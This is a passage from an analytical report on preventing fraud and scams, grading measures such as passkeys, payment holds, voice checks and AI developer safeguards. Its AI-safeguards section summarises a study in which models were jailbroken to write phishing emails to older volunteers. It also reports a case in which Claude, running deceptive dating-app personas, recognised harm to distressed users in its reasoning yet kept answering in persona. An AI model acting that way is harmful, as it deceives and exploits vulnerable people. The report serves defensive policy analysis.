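An assessor should therefore record both a measure's place in the hierarchy, which describes how it acts on the hazard, and its grade, which describes what happens to the protection if the target is deceived, hurried or distracted.

### Estimating what a measure prevents

Neither the grade nor the level gives the size of the effect. A simple product gives a rough estimate:

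share of loss prevented = coverage × probability that the required human act happens × efficacy when it does

Coverage is the share of losses that passes through the point where the measure acts. It should be measured in money rather than cases, because a few large frauds can cost more than many small ones. The probability of the human act accounts for everything on the list from step 3. Efficacy is the share of the covered loss that the measure then prevents.

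The numbers in this example are invented. A bank trains customers who account for 60% of its fraud losses. When a criminal approaches these customers, they notice and act 25% of the time, which saves 90% of the money at stake. The bank also introduces a default payment hold that covers 70% of losses. Customers cannot waive the hold, so the probability of the human act is 1, and staff find and cancel half of the fraudulent payments.

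| Invented example | Coverage | Probability of the human act | Efficacy | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 13.5% |
| Default payment hold | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 35% |
| Both, if independent | | | | 43.8% |
| Hold with its coverage cut | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 5% |

The two savings can't be added together, because both measures would stop some of the same frauds. Training lets 86.5% of the losses through and the hold lets 65% through. If the measures work independently, both together let through 0.865 × 0.65, or 56.2%, and prevent 43.8%. For any number of independent measures, the share of losses prevented is 1 minus the product of the shares they let through. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth," and applies this arithmetic to attacks on AI systems.

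Now suppose vigilance fails entirely, perhaps because criminals have found a script the training did not anticipate. Training then prevents nothing, but the hold still prevents 35%. The bank's protection falls by 8.8 percentage points, from 43.8% to 35%, so a fifth of it depended on customers' vigilance.

But a measure can depend very little on vigilance and still be ineffective. If the bank cuts the hold's coverage to 10% of losses, say by applying it only to very large payments, the hold prevents 5% of losses. That is less than the training prevents, but a regulator that checked only the grade would still prefer the hold, because its grade is still 2.

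The estimate for the hold also assumes that bank staff do the checking. Some holds only give the customer a day to think. These save money only if she or someone close to her becomes suspicious, so they belong at grade 4, even though she has more time and may be calmer. Any displacement would also have to be subtracted from the hold's 35%.

The three factors are hard to measure. Ho and colleagues recommend comparing outcomes with and without the defence, since some targets refuse the request anyway. They cite an attempt to impersonate a Ferrari executive, which failed when the recipient asked a question the impostor could not answer. If a deepfake detector had been running on that call, it might have been credited with preventing the loss, even though the recipient had done so.

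### Why layers fail together

The 43.8% figure assumes that the two measures work independently, which is seldom realistic. If the hold would have saved every customer whom training saves, the two measures together prevent only 35%. If they save entirely different customers, they prevent 48.5%. Optional protections probably overlap a good deal, because the customers who attend a course are likely to be the ones who set up account alerts.

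Worse, one trick can defeat several layers. Sharon Brightwell's caller gave her a reason to mislead the bank, and the same kind of story can persuade a customer to ignore a warning screen and say nothing to her family. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws safety lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, treats this as a common-cause failure. If two barriers each fail independently 10% of the time, both fail in 1% of cases. If a shared cause also defeats both in 5% of cases, the joint failure rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. Most of that comes from the shared cause, so improving either barrier would achieve little.

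Two-person approval is weak if both employees join the same fake video call. The second approver adds much more protection by checking the request through another channel.

Layers can also weaken one another. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people handle 300 emails in a simulated clerical job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock call this a prevalence paradox, because people get worse at catching the remaining attacks as automatic filters remove more of them. This affects filters on calls and messages more than payment holds, which come too late to change how often a customer hears from criminals. The filter is still worth having, but an estimate will be too high if it still assumes a 0.25 probability that a person catches an attack after the filter is added.

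Staff who review the interactions that a defence interrupts see attacks far more often than customers do. In Ho and colleagues' example, one interaction in 1,000 is an attack, but attacks make up 90 of the 1,089 interrupted interactions, or about 8%. If the finding from the email experiment also applies to these staff, a filter makes detection harder for the target and easier for the reviewer, which is another reason to give the job to the reviewer.

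Criminals copy one another, so their attacks are not independent. *Defense in Depth* (2019), a mathematical treatment of layered security, notes that attackers as well as defences may be alike, and that adding more defences compensates less for their weaknesses when they tend to fail together. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes how nuclear plant operators use safety equipment of different designs or from different manufacturers, in case one has an unknown fault. The equivalent for fraud is to use measures that rely on different evidence. Software that detects cloned voices and training that teaches people to hear them both rely on the sound, so a better clone may defeat both, whereas a check on the receiving account does not depend on the voice.

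### Sixteen measures graded

The grades below apply to each measure as the table describes it, because a small change in design can move a measure by two grades. Later sections give the evidence on how well the measures work.

| Measure | Stage | What the target has to do | Grade | Level in the hierarchy | Whose vigilance replaces the target's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer gives no public email address to staff who do not need one | Delivery | Nothing | 0 | Elimination | Nobody's |
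| Contact form replaces an employee's public address | Delivery | Nothing | 0 | Substitution | Support team |
| AI model refuses to clone a voice without the speaker's consent | Creation | Nothing | 0 | Engineering | Developer's abuse team |
| Phone network blocks calls that show a forged number | Delivery | Nothing | 0 | Engineering | Network's fraud team |
| Platform removes scam advertisements before anyone sees them | Delivery | Nothing | 0 | Engineering | Moderators |
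| Receiving bank freezes suspected mule accounts | Moving the money | Nothing | 0 | Engineering | Receiving bank's staff |
| Security key | Login | Register it once | 1 | Engineering | Nobody's |
| Opt-in account lock that is slow to undo | Payment | Switch it on once | 1 | Engineering | Staff who handle requests to unlock |
| Payment hold with checks by the bank | Payment | Wait | 2 | Engineering | Sending bank's staff |
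| Two-person approval, enforced by software | Payment | Accept that a colleague must confirm | 2 | Administrative | Second approver |
| Rule that staff ring back on a known number | Payment | Follow it at every request, even under pressure | 3 | Administrative | Nobody's |
| Payee name check that only warns | Payment | Read the result and cancel | 3 | Awareness | Nobody's |
| General scam warning on the payment screen | Payment | Read it, apply it to the case and cancel | 3 | Awareness | Nobody's |
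| Visible label on AI-generated media | Trust-building | See it and draw the right conclusion | 3 | Awareness | Nobody's |
| Family safe word | Trust-building | Think of asking for it and insist | 4 | Personal protective | Nobody's |
| Training to recognise cloned voices | Trust-building | Notice the fake and act | 4 | Administrative to provide, personal protective to use | Nobody's |

Most measures at grades 0 to 2 work because someone other than the target does the checking. At grades 3 and 4, every entry in the last column is "nobody's", so the target's mistake is final unless another measure catches it.

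### Four hard cases

A payee name check that only warns the customer gets a 3, with doubtful coverage. When she enters a new payee's details, the bank's software automatically compares the name she typed with the name on the receiving account. This resembles an engineering control, but she must still decide whether to act on the message, and a criminal who expects it can tell her that the account belongs to the firm's solicitor. He can also give her the real account name. In the purchase, investment and romance scams behind most British APP losses, victims pay the person they intend to pay, so the check may well report a match.

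Cranor distinguishes passive warnings, which people can overlook, from active ones that interrupt them, such as a browser page that blocks a suspect site until the user overrides it. A more active name check would be easier for customers to notice, but its grade would remain 3 as long as they could override it. If the bank refused mismatched payments, the grade would fall to 2, but the bank would also block honest payments to people who changed their names when they married or firms that trade under another name.

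The grade of an opt-in account lock depends on how easily the customer can lift it. She might tell her bank to refuse all transfers above a certain amount. If lifting the limit takes two days or a visit to a branch, she has made the decision in advance, while calm, and the lock gets a 1. If she can lift it in the app within a minute, a criminal can talk her through the steps, so the lock only adds an extra screen and gets a 3.

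Take-up is the other difficulty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a slow lock is available for accounts with 90% of losses, that 5% of customers switch it on, and that it prevents 80% of the losses on their accounts. It then prevents 3.6% of all losses. If the bank switched it on for everyone and 70% of customers kept it, it would prevent 50.4%. The customers who opt in are probably also more careful than average, so even the 3.6% may include losses they would have avoided anyway. Making the lock a default would raise its grade from 1 to 2 while making it more effective, which is a good reason not to read the grades as a ranking of effectiveness.

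Content labels that use the same technology can get different grades, depending on who has to read the record behind them. The C2PA content-credentials standard attaches a record of a file's origin when someone creates the file. If people have to open that record themselves, the grade is 4, because they must already be suspicious. If a platform displays a label on a video, the grade is 3, because the label is a prompt. If the platform uses the record to block certain material automatically, the grade is 0, because the audience has nothing to do.

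Labels also have gaps in coverage. Ho and colleagues point out that re-encoding or screen capture can remove the record, and that the record establishes where a file came from but not what anyone intends to do with it. A company may label an honest advertisement as AI-generated, while a fraudster's clip carries no label. Viewers who have learned to expect labels might trust the clip more than they otherwise would.

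Reimbursement does not belong on the scale. A rule that makes banks refund victims is a liability rule. It determines who bears the loss after the criminal has the money, so by itself it prevents no fraud. The victim still has to realise what happened, report it and perhaps show that she took reasonable care. An assessor should record these requirements separately, because they affect whether she gets her money back.

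A refund rule can still change the other entries in the table. A bank that has to pay for scams has a reason to extend its holds, hire more fraud staff and close mule accounts sooner. Customers who expect a refund might take less care, which would lower the human probability for measures at grades 3 and 4 but hardly affect those at grade 0.

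## Removing or replacing what the fraud depends on

To break into an account, a criminal usually needs a password that he can trick its owner into revealing. Other frauds depend on a bank that accepts a familiar voice as proof of identity, on customers who expect links in messages from their bank, or on a voice-cloning tool and a few facts about the target's family. Elimination removes these things, and substitution replaces them with something less useful to criminals. At best, both protect people who never notice the scam, though some of the measures below still require vigilance. Substitutes also bring new risks, which NIOSH advises employers to compare with the original ones.

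### Passwords and texted codes

A password works for anyone who types it, so a fake login page only has to collect it. Many sites text the customer a code as a second check, but a fake page can collect that too. Thomas and Moscicki (2019), in *New research*, a Google post about account hijacking, show one that tests the password while the victim waits and then asks for the code.

A passkey is a login credential with no secret for the customer to read out or type. Her phone or computer can hold it, or a separate security key. A login works like this:

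1. At registration, the device creates two mathematically linked keys. It sends the public key to the website and keeps the private key, filed under the website's address.
2. At each login, the website sends a fresh random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser passes the challenge to the device, together with the address of the page that is actually open.
4. The device looks for a private key filed under that address. If it finds one, the customer typically unlocks it with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device uses it to sign the challenge and the address.
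5. The website checks the signature against the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

Suppose a criminal lures her to a copy of her bank's page whose address differs by one letter. The device finds no key for that address, so it signs nothing. The criminal can fetch a genuine challenge from the bank and pass it on, but the browser still reports the address of the fake page. The login fails even if she believes the page is real and keeps trying.

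In a year-long study with two American universities, Google compared the extra checks it makes when a login looks suspicious. Thomas and Moscicki report the share of attacks each check blocked.

| Extra check | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, such as the last sign-in location | Effective (no figure) | As low as 10% | Similarly weak (no figure) |
| Code texted to a phone | 100% | 96% | 76% |
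| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |

No user who relied exclusively on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the study. The post does not say how many such users there were, and people who choose a security key are probably more careful than most. Google's workforce is a better test because the company made the keys compulsory for all employees in early 2017. In *Google says none of its employees have been phished*, Thubron quotes the company as saying it has had no reported or confirmed account takeovers since then, among more than 85,000 staff.

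These results are old, and the 96% for texted codes probably overstates their protection today, since it depended on how many bulk phishers collected codes in real time. That is now the usual method in Singapore, where most phishing in 2025 involved victims who gave away card details along with the code needed to approve a purchase, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. The major banks there have stopped texting codes for card payments to customers who have a digital token, which approves transactions in the bank's app. But the police count codes from tokens among those that victims hand over. A token protects against someone who intercepts text messages, but it does much less against the more important threat, a fake page, if the customer can still pass on the code.

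Passkeys are now common. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind the standard, estimates that 5 billion are in use. In its April survey of 11,000 adults in ten countries, *The State of Passkeys 2026*, 75% had enabled one on at least one account, and 49% said they used passkeys most of the time or whenever possible. Records from large companies suggest less use. The FIDO Alliance's *Passkey Index* (2025) drew on nine members, including Amazon, Google and PayPal. Biometric Update's *New benchmarking tool shows passkeys boost conversion success* reports that 93% of accounts could use a passkey, 36% of those had one (about a third of all accounts), and passkeys accounted for 26% of sign-ins. The survey came six months later, which may explain part of the gap, but people also tend to overstate good habits.

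Substitution is complete only when the website stops accepting the password, and most employers have not reached that point. In the same 2026 survey, 68% of 1,400 large employers were deploying or testing passkeys, but at 57% staff still signed in mostly with a password, with or without a code. While the password still works, a criminal can ignore the passkey and ask for the password. The Texas hospital made the same mistake with its old needles. Among employers that had begun the change, 32% reported fewer phishing incidents, but that figure does not show how large the reductions were.

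Attackers can still get into accounts that have no password, for example through account recovery. People lose phones, so every site needs a way to readmit users without their passkeys. If the site uses an emailed link or a texted code, attackers will claim to have lost their phones. In a company, they can call the helpdesk. The FIDO Alliance found that 89% of employers were confident they could restore access after a lost passkey. Of those, 40% relied on a manager or colleague to help verify the person, and a cloned voice might well pass that check if it takes place by phone. Registering a second device in advance, which 41% of the confident employers relied on, avoids most of the problem.

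Criminals can also get into an account by stealing a session token, which the website gives the browser after a login so that the customer does not have to sign in again for every page. Malicious software on the customer's computer can copy the token, which lets the criminal use the account without logging in. Websites can limit the damage by ending sessions sooner, tying them to one device, or asking for the passkey again before a payment or a change of contact details.

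Honest customers also face a greater risk of being locked out. When Google challenged users in an experiment, 38% did not have their phone with them, and another 34% could not recall their secondary email address. Google gave this as a reason for not challenging every login. A bank that moves to passkeys has to plan for customers in the same position, and any fallback it offers them must be harder for a fraudster to get past than the password was.

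### The voice as a password

Some banks let customers prove who they are on the phone with software that compares their voice to a stored voiceprint, which suits people who forget passwords. Voice cloning undermines this check because a voice is not secret and people can't change theirs after someone has copied it.

In 2023, a Vice reporter broke into his own bank account with a cloned voice, and a Guardian Australia reporter used a free tool and four minutes of his own speech to get into his account with Centrelink, the Australian benefits service, according to Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud*. The agency claimed that its check included "liveness detection", meant to tell a living speaker from a recording or a clone, according to Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication*. Both reporters were attacking their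 own accounts, which made it easier to get good recordings and the other details they needed, but cloning tools have improved a good deal since.

OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (March 2024) called for banks to phase out voice authentication. ValidSoft's *Security Implications of OpenAI's Voice Engine* (2024) rejected the idea as a retreat from a growing threat. ValidSoft sells voice checks, so it had a commercial interest in keeping voice authentication. Its position is reasonable if software can reliably tell clones from live speech, but a bank would then depend on its detector keeping up with every new cloning model. The bank could instead use a form of proof that voice cloning does not affect.

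Many banks have kept the voice check. In 2026 Lloyds Bank was still inviting customers to enrol on its *Voice ID* page, and the Irish bank AIB was doing the same in *What is Voice ID?*, with the phrase "My Voice is my Password". American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* describes banks as rethinking how much they can rely on such checks. Amazon set May 2026 as the end of support for the voice check in its call-centre service, but recommended another supplier's product to customers. A consultant quoted in Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* attributed the decision to Amazon's lack of investment and expertise, so it is poor evidence that the industry is giving up on voice checks.

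It is also unclear how much money is lost to fraud that gets past voice checks. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that voice fraud in banking grew by roughly 30% in 2025. That figure covers voice fraud in general, including clones that deceive people, so it gives little idea of how often a clone defeats a bank's software.

A bank that drops the voice check needs a better replacement. Security questions are the obvious candidate but a bad one, because criminals can research the answers or ask the customer for them, and such questions had the worst figures in Google's study. They also shut out honest people. The New Zealand Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer* (2026) concerns an older woman who failed her bank's questions on the phone and lost her online banking. She said it made her feel like a scammer.

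Asking callers to confirm their identity in the bank's app is stronger, but not everyone can use an app. In another New Zealand case, *Bank's authentication change did not discriminate against older customers* (2025), the ombudsman accepted a move to app-based checks because the bank still served people by phone and at branches. Criminals will try the phone route, so it needs checks as strong as those in the app. They can also attack the app check by ringing the bank and the customer at the same time and telling the customer to approve the prompt that appears. The bank can make that harder by stating in the prompt exactly what she is approving, though she then has to read it and judge it correctly.

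Ending voice checks protects accounts even when the customer notices nothing. It would not have helped Sharon Brightwell, because the caller had to convince only her, and she withdrew the money herself.

### Links in bank messages

By mid-January 2022, at least 469 customers of the Singaporean bank OCBC had fallen for fake text alerts and lost at least S$8.5 million. The criminals had forged the bank's official text channel, according to Malay Mail (2022). On 19 January, Singapore's financial regulator and banking association announced that banks would remove clickable links from emails and texts to retail customers within two weeks (MAS and ABS, 2022). The bank DBS also stopped sending non-essential texts (DBS, 2022).

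The banks could remove only their own links, and criminals went on sending theirs, so the measure only resembles elimination. It helps a customer who receives a link only if she remembers that banks no longer send them and doesn't click. It therefore scores 4 on the vigilance scale, the same as a family safe word. The regulator and the banks seem to have understood this, since they called customer vigilance "of paramount importance" in the same announcement.

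OCBC's history suggests the effect would be modest. In its *Media Statement on anti-scam security measures* (2022), the bank said it had never texted customers links about banking transactions, though it had used links in marketing until 11 January. So for account alerts, OCBC's customers already had the protection the new rule was meant to give, and hundreds still followed the fake links. Few can have known that their bank never sent such links. A public rule that covers every bank is easier to learn, which is probably its main advantage.

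The scam has continued. The Singapore Police Force's *Joint Statement By SPF And DBS On The Persistence Of Phishing Scams* (2024) reports at least 219 victims of fake bank texts in the first two weeks of January 2024, with losses of at least S$446,000. Its *Advisory on phishing scams involving impersonation of POSB* (2025) extended the warning to iMessage and RCS, which carry messages over the internet instead of the ordinary text network. Its *Advisory On Phishing Scams Involving Emails That Impersonate DBS Bank Limited* (2026) reports at least 72 cases and S$484,000 in losses between 15 January and 27 March 2026. To steal texted codes, those emails told customers that the digital token that had replaced the codes had expired.

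Phishing losses in Singapore fell by about a third in 2025, to S$39.9 million, but these totals don't show how much removing links from bank messages contributed. Banks had stopped sending links three years earlier, and the country had also introduced many other measures, including a registry of approved text senders. In January 2022, the banks also agreed to wait at least 12 hours before activating a new token, which gives a victim time to react.

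Removing links may help filters more than customers. If no bank sends links, a phone network or email provider can block any message that appears to come from a bank and contains a link, with little risk of stopping a genuine one. The customer would then have nothing to remember, and the grade would fall from 4 to 0. A passkey would have protected the OCBC customers even after they followed the link, because they would have had no password to give away. Removing links also creates a risk, because customers then have to find their bank's site themselves, and some will use a search engine and may click a fraudulent advertisement.

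### Withholding a voice-cloning tool

In late 2022, OpenAI developed Voice Engine, a model that imitates a speaker from a 15-second recording. In 2023 it used the model for ChatGPT's spoken replies and for a text-to-speech service with six preset voices recorded by professional actors, according to *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). Users could make the voices read any text but could not add voices of their own. In March 2024 the company showed the cloning ability to a small group of partners and chose not to release it widely.

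Restraint also limited the tool's beneficial uses. One of the partners used a recording from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, and another built voices for people who cannot speak. The first was possible because the tool needs only fifteen seconds of audio, which also makes it useful to a fraudster.

OpenAI has since relaxed the limits. In December 2025, it announced broader access to custom voices for eligible business customers (Salama 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice*). These customers must supply a recording of the speaker's consent, a safeguard that the next section examines. According to its current developer guide, OpenAI also offers all API customers voices made from a written description, without a recording.

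The described voice is a good example of substitution. Most companies want a pleasant voice for their support line and don't need to copy a particular person. A described voice meets that need without providing a tool for impersonating a victim's daughter. But it doesn't prevent other frauds. A criminal posing as a bank's fraud team would want to sound like the voice in OpenAI's sample description, a calm, reassuring adult who works in customer support.

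Whether withholding a tool prevents fraud depends on what else criminals can use. The share of cloning frauds prevented is roughly the share that would have used the tool, multiplied by the share of those criminals who can find no adequate alternative. With invented numbers, if 20% of cloning frauds would have used the tool and 5% of the criminals behind them have no adequate alternative, withholding it prevents 1% of cloning frauds. If the tool is far ahead of its rivals and 80% of those criminals have no adequate alternative, withholding it prevents 16% until the rivals catch up.

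Voice Engine was probably much closer to the first case. The reporter who fooled Centrelink used a free tool a year before OpenAI's announcement, and commercial services have since made cloning even easier, as the ABA Banking Journal notes. OpenAI seems to have accepted that cloning would spread anyway. In the announcement, it wrote that people needed to understand where the technology was heading "whether we ultimately deploy it widely ourselves or not", and it urged others to prepare.

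A developer that holds back can therefore provide extra time, mainly when it is well ahead or its competitors also hold back. That time helps only if banks and others use it. Two years after OpenAI's warning, Lloyds and AIB still offered voice checks.

### Personal data

A tailored scam needs facts about the target. An employer that removes its staff directory from the web, or a company that deletes customer records it no longer needs, puts some of these facts out of scammers' reach. These measures require nothing of the target, so they get a 0. König's proposal to give fewer employees a public email address works similarly, though König admits that this is getting harder because so many cloud services require an address that outsiders can reach.

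Data reduction can prevent only a limited amount of fraud, for three reasons. First, much of the information is already out, often through no fault of the person concerned. In the FIDO Alliance's survey, 16% of adults had been notified in the past year that their password or data had been exposed, and deleting the original does not delete the criminals' copies. Second, voice cloning needs less and less recorded speech. Most private individuals have less than four minutes of it online, but many have posted a video with 15 seconds of talking, and a voicemail greeting may be nearly enough. Third, some frauds need no personal information to begin. The scam compounds described earlier often start with a "wrong number" message to a stranger, who then supplies the details in conversation.

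Making the data useless to criminals may be more productive. A birth date or a mother's maiden name is valuable to a thief mainly because some banks still accept it as proof of identity. If banks stopped, a leaked birth date would no longer help anyone pass their identity checks, although a caller could still use it to sound convincing.

A firm that hides its staff and phone numbers too thoroughly can also make impersonation harder to detect, because people check a suspicious caller by looking up the company and ringing back. A supplier who can't do this has no independent way to find out whether the firm's new accounts manager exists. A public switchboard number solves most of this problem without exposing individual employees.

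### When the target sends the money herself

Fraud in which a deceived person willingly makes the payment can't be stopped this way. It depends on the victim's ability to send her own money to someone she has chosen, and a bank that removed that ability would be of little use to her. A passkey confirms that the real customer is logging in, so it can't stop a scam in which the real customer makes the payment.

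Singapore's police found that in 81.8% of the scams reported in 2025, victims made the transfer themselves and the criminals never gained control of the account. Phishing accounted for only 4.4% of the money lost, so even a perfect replacement for passwords and codes would have saved little of the S$913 million total. Investment scams and callers who posed as government officials together accounted for 63%. Better logins and card checks could prevent a larger share of losses in Britain, where unauthorised fraud still makes up 55% of payment fraud losses, although the two countries do not count the same things.

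The Singapore Police Force describes a newer version of the government-official scam in which the caller has the victim open a cryptocurrency account, fund it from her bank and then transfer the coins to him. Because she opens the account herself, she can pass every identity check.

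## Safeguards built and run by AI developers

Better logins can't protect a customer who is deceived into logging in and sending the money herself. But if the criminal used an AI model to write his messages or imitate a voice, a developer that runs the model on its own computers can intervene. It can train the model to refuse, scan requests and answers, close criminals' accounts and check who its customers are. It can also require proof that a speaker agreed to a voice clone, and mark the output so that other firms' systems recognise it. These measures all score 0 on the vigilance scale because they require nothing of the target, who will probably never know they exist. The developer's staff and software must detect the fraud instead, and they can observe only part of it.

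### Refusals and classifiers

Developers train a language model to refuse harmful requests by giving it examples of such requests paired with refusals, until it also refuses similar requests that were not among the examples. A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads the request, the answer or both and scores how likely they are to break the rules. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the system blocks the answer or sends the conversation to a reviewer. The developer can change the threshold without retraining the main model.

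Refusals have failed in tests. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes one in which 108 older volunteers in California received the resulting phishing emails. Twelve of them (11%) clicked a link. Each volunteer received one to three emails, so the rate per email was 4.5% (12 of 268). The study gives little idea of how much fraud better refusals would prevent, because a click is several steps short of a loss and no comparison group received emails written by people. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful than usual. One of the 12, a retired physician aged 85, said his bank had recently declined a transaction that would have lost him money in a real scam.

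The six models that Heiding and Lermen tested also differed widely in how often they refused, and a criminal can switch to one that refuses less often. All six date from 2025, and newer models may well refuse more often. But better training cannot fully solve the problem because, as Heiding and Lermen point out, malicious and legitimate messages can be identical in form. A supplier's notice of new bank details is routine if the supplier sent it and fraudulent if a criminal did. The model has only the text, and a model that refused to write such notices would be useless to an honest accounts department.

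Much of what scammers ask for is even more innocent. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that most scammers' interactions with ChatGPT were simple tasks such as translation. One group, probably based in Nigeria, asked the model to check its draft advertisements against a platform's published rules, as a careful advertiser might. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which mostly concerns hacking, finds that malicious users' most common requests resemble everyone else's. Some asked for the structure of a large company's finance department, which a salesperson might also request but which would help them tailor a phishing email.

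Strict filters would also obstruct people who are trying to protect themselves. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. Someone who wants a message checked has to show it to the model, so a classifier that reacted only to the wording would block both her and the scammer. OpenAI does not explain its estimate and benefits from a favourable ratio, but such a filter would not be worth using even if the true ratio were much lower.

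Classifiers do better when the harmful content is distinctive. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company's classifiers robustly guard the areas of biology they were designed to restrict, but that a growing range of research with both good and bad uses falls outside them. Most scam text is closer to this mixed-use research. Forged documents are an exception. A Cambodian scam network that OpenAI banned in 2026 had used ChatGPT to produce images of passports and legal notices. A developer can refuse requests for a realistic passport in someone else's name without inconveniencing many honest customers.

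### Account monitoring and bans

A single request may look innocent even when the account as a whole looks suspicious. In one day, the same person might write as a lonely engineer and as a police officer, and ask for translations of replies from dozens of strangers. Investigators therefore look for patterns across conversations, and use payment details, network addresses and reports from other companies to link related accounts. They then ban those accounts and share what they have learned.

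OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes the Cambodian network with the forged passports. Its members combined romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams. Some also drafted staff announcements and kept records of workers' debts and fines, which suggested forced labour. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI believes the network may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Members wrote of victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify those losses.

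Developers have difficulty recognizing fraud because they see the request but not the victim. WhatsApp could see accounts approaching strangers, a bank might have seen the payments, and OpenAI saw people asking for translations. A developer usually learns that a request was part of a fraud only when it combines its own records with someone else's.

A single conversation can reveal little about the operation behind it, as a case described by Anthropic shows. A studio in China built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were personas run by Anthropic's model, Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Claude produced about 2.36 million messages, about 90 per person. The apps charged for messages and matches beyond a quota, so the studio earned money by keeping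 people talking. Hired workers handled the live video calls that might otherwise have exposed the scheme, and the studio's software tracked which customers had begun to suspect a bot.

The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service, and neither the charges nor the deception was visible in any exchange. Claude stayed in character in effectively every conversation Anthropic sampled. In a few, including some where the person had mentioned a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning before answering but still answered in persona. Missing information was therefore not the only problem, and a refusal in those conversations might have protected someone.

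The studio also split its work among models from different AI companies. A model from another provider suggested replies for the hired workers, and a third model edited the profile pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that such groups may use different models at different stages of their work. In a Cambodian case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia used both hand-written ChatGPT requests and an automated chatbot. Each provider may see only part of an operation, so sharing information is more valuable than it would be if one company saw everything. Anthropic passed its findings to other AI developers. It also gave Apple and Google the identities behind the apps, which the studio had designed to hide their payment system during app-store reviews.

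Bans clearly interrupt scams, but for how long is less clear. OpenAI says that large scam centres very often try to restart after a ban, with changes meant to avoid detection. A simple calculation shows what matters. If a group works for *t* days before each ban and needs *d* days to get going again, bans cost it a share of its working time equal to

d ÷ (t + d)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer takes 30 days to detect a group and the group takes two days to restart. The group loses about 6% of its time to restarting. If the developer detects it after five days, that rises to 29%. If detection still takes 30 days but restarting takes 20, the group loses 40%. A group with spare accounts ready can restart at once, so it loses almost no time however quickly the developer acts.

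The companies' threat reports include neither the figures needed for this calculation nor an estimate of the money that bans have saved. They also describe selected cases, which Anthropic calls the most notable and novel rather than typical. To learn whether bans work, a regulator should ask for the median time from a scam account's first use to its ban and the share of banned groups that return within a month.

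### Checking who the customer is

Identity checks make it harder for a banned customer to open a new account, which is supposed to slow their return. A developer can ask for a verified phone number, a payment card, a government identity document or a company registration. These records also give the police a starting point for an investigation, but they do not show whether a customer is honest.

Many providers have required very little information to open an account. Consumer Reports, an American organisation, tested six voice-cloning companies in 2025 and found that four required only a name and an email address, according to Claburn in The Register. Criminals have also automated sign-up. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes software that registers accounts in bulk and uses up each free trial before moving on to the next account. Google's *Our latest fraud and scams advisory* reports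 that fraudsters who pose as police forces in South Asia, Southeast Asia and the Gulf also register ordinary online accounts in bulk.

Stricter checks would stop casual offenders more reliably than organised ones. Anthropic found that resellers of access to its models open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. That case involved copying Claude's abilities rather than defrauding individuals, but a scam group could buy from the same kind of reseller. In another case, data thieves spent about three weeks using an AI access key stolen from a business. An identity check on the account holder would have passed, because the key belonged to a legitimate customer.

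Identity checks also burden honest people. Some do not have the right documents, and others have good reasons not to give a chatbot company a copy of their passport, which criminals could later steal. It therefore seems sensible to require stricter checks for riskier tools. A company might ask for only an email address from someone who wants help with a letter, but could reasonably require proof of identity from someone who wants to clone voices.

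### Consent before cloning a voice

In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* examined products from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. It concluded that four of the six had not taken basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The testers used existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only required them to tick a box or similarly declare that they had the legal right to clone the voice. According to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), the testers easily made clones with these four companies' products from publicly available recordings, and the products had no technical means of confirming the speaker's consent.

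A ticked box only records a promise from someone who may be dishonest, so it may help in a later lawsuit but does nothing to stop a criminal. Descript went further by requiring a recorded consent statement, and Resemble AI also had somewhat better protection. IT Brew reports that neither was foolproof and that Consumer Reports considered Descript's check easy to get around.

A stronger check could work like this:

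1. The customer uploads a recording of the voice.
2. The service displays a sentence that it has just generated, so that nobody can have recorded it beforehand.
3. The speaker reads the sentence aloud within a short time.
4. Software checks that the words are right, that the speech is live, and that the voice matches the uploaded recording.
5. The service creates the clone only if the recording passes every check.

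If the criminals in Florida had tried to use such a service, they would have needed Sharon Brightwell's daughter to read a sentence for them, and the safeguard would not have required Brightwell herself to do anything.

This check is a form of voice authentication, so a clone made with another tool may fool it, as with the voice checks at banks. But a criminal who fools a consent check gets only another clone of a voice he could already imitate. Unless the new clone is much better, that is worth much less to him than the account access he might get by fooling a bank's check.

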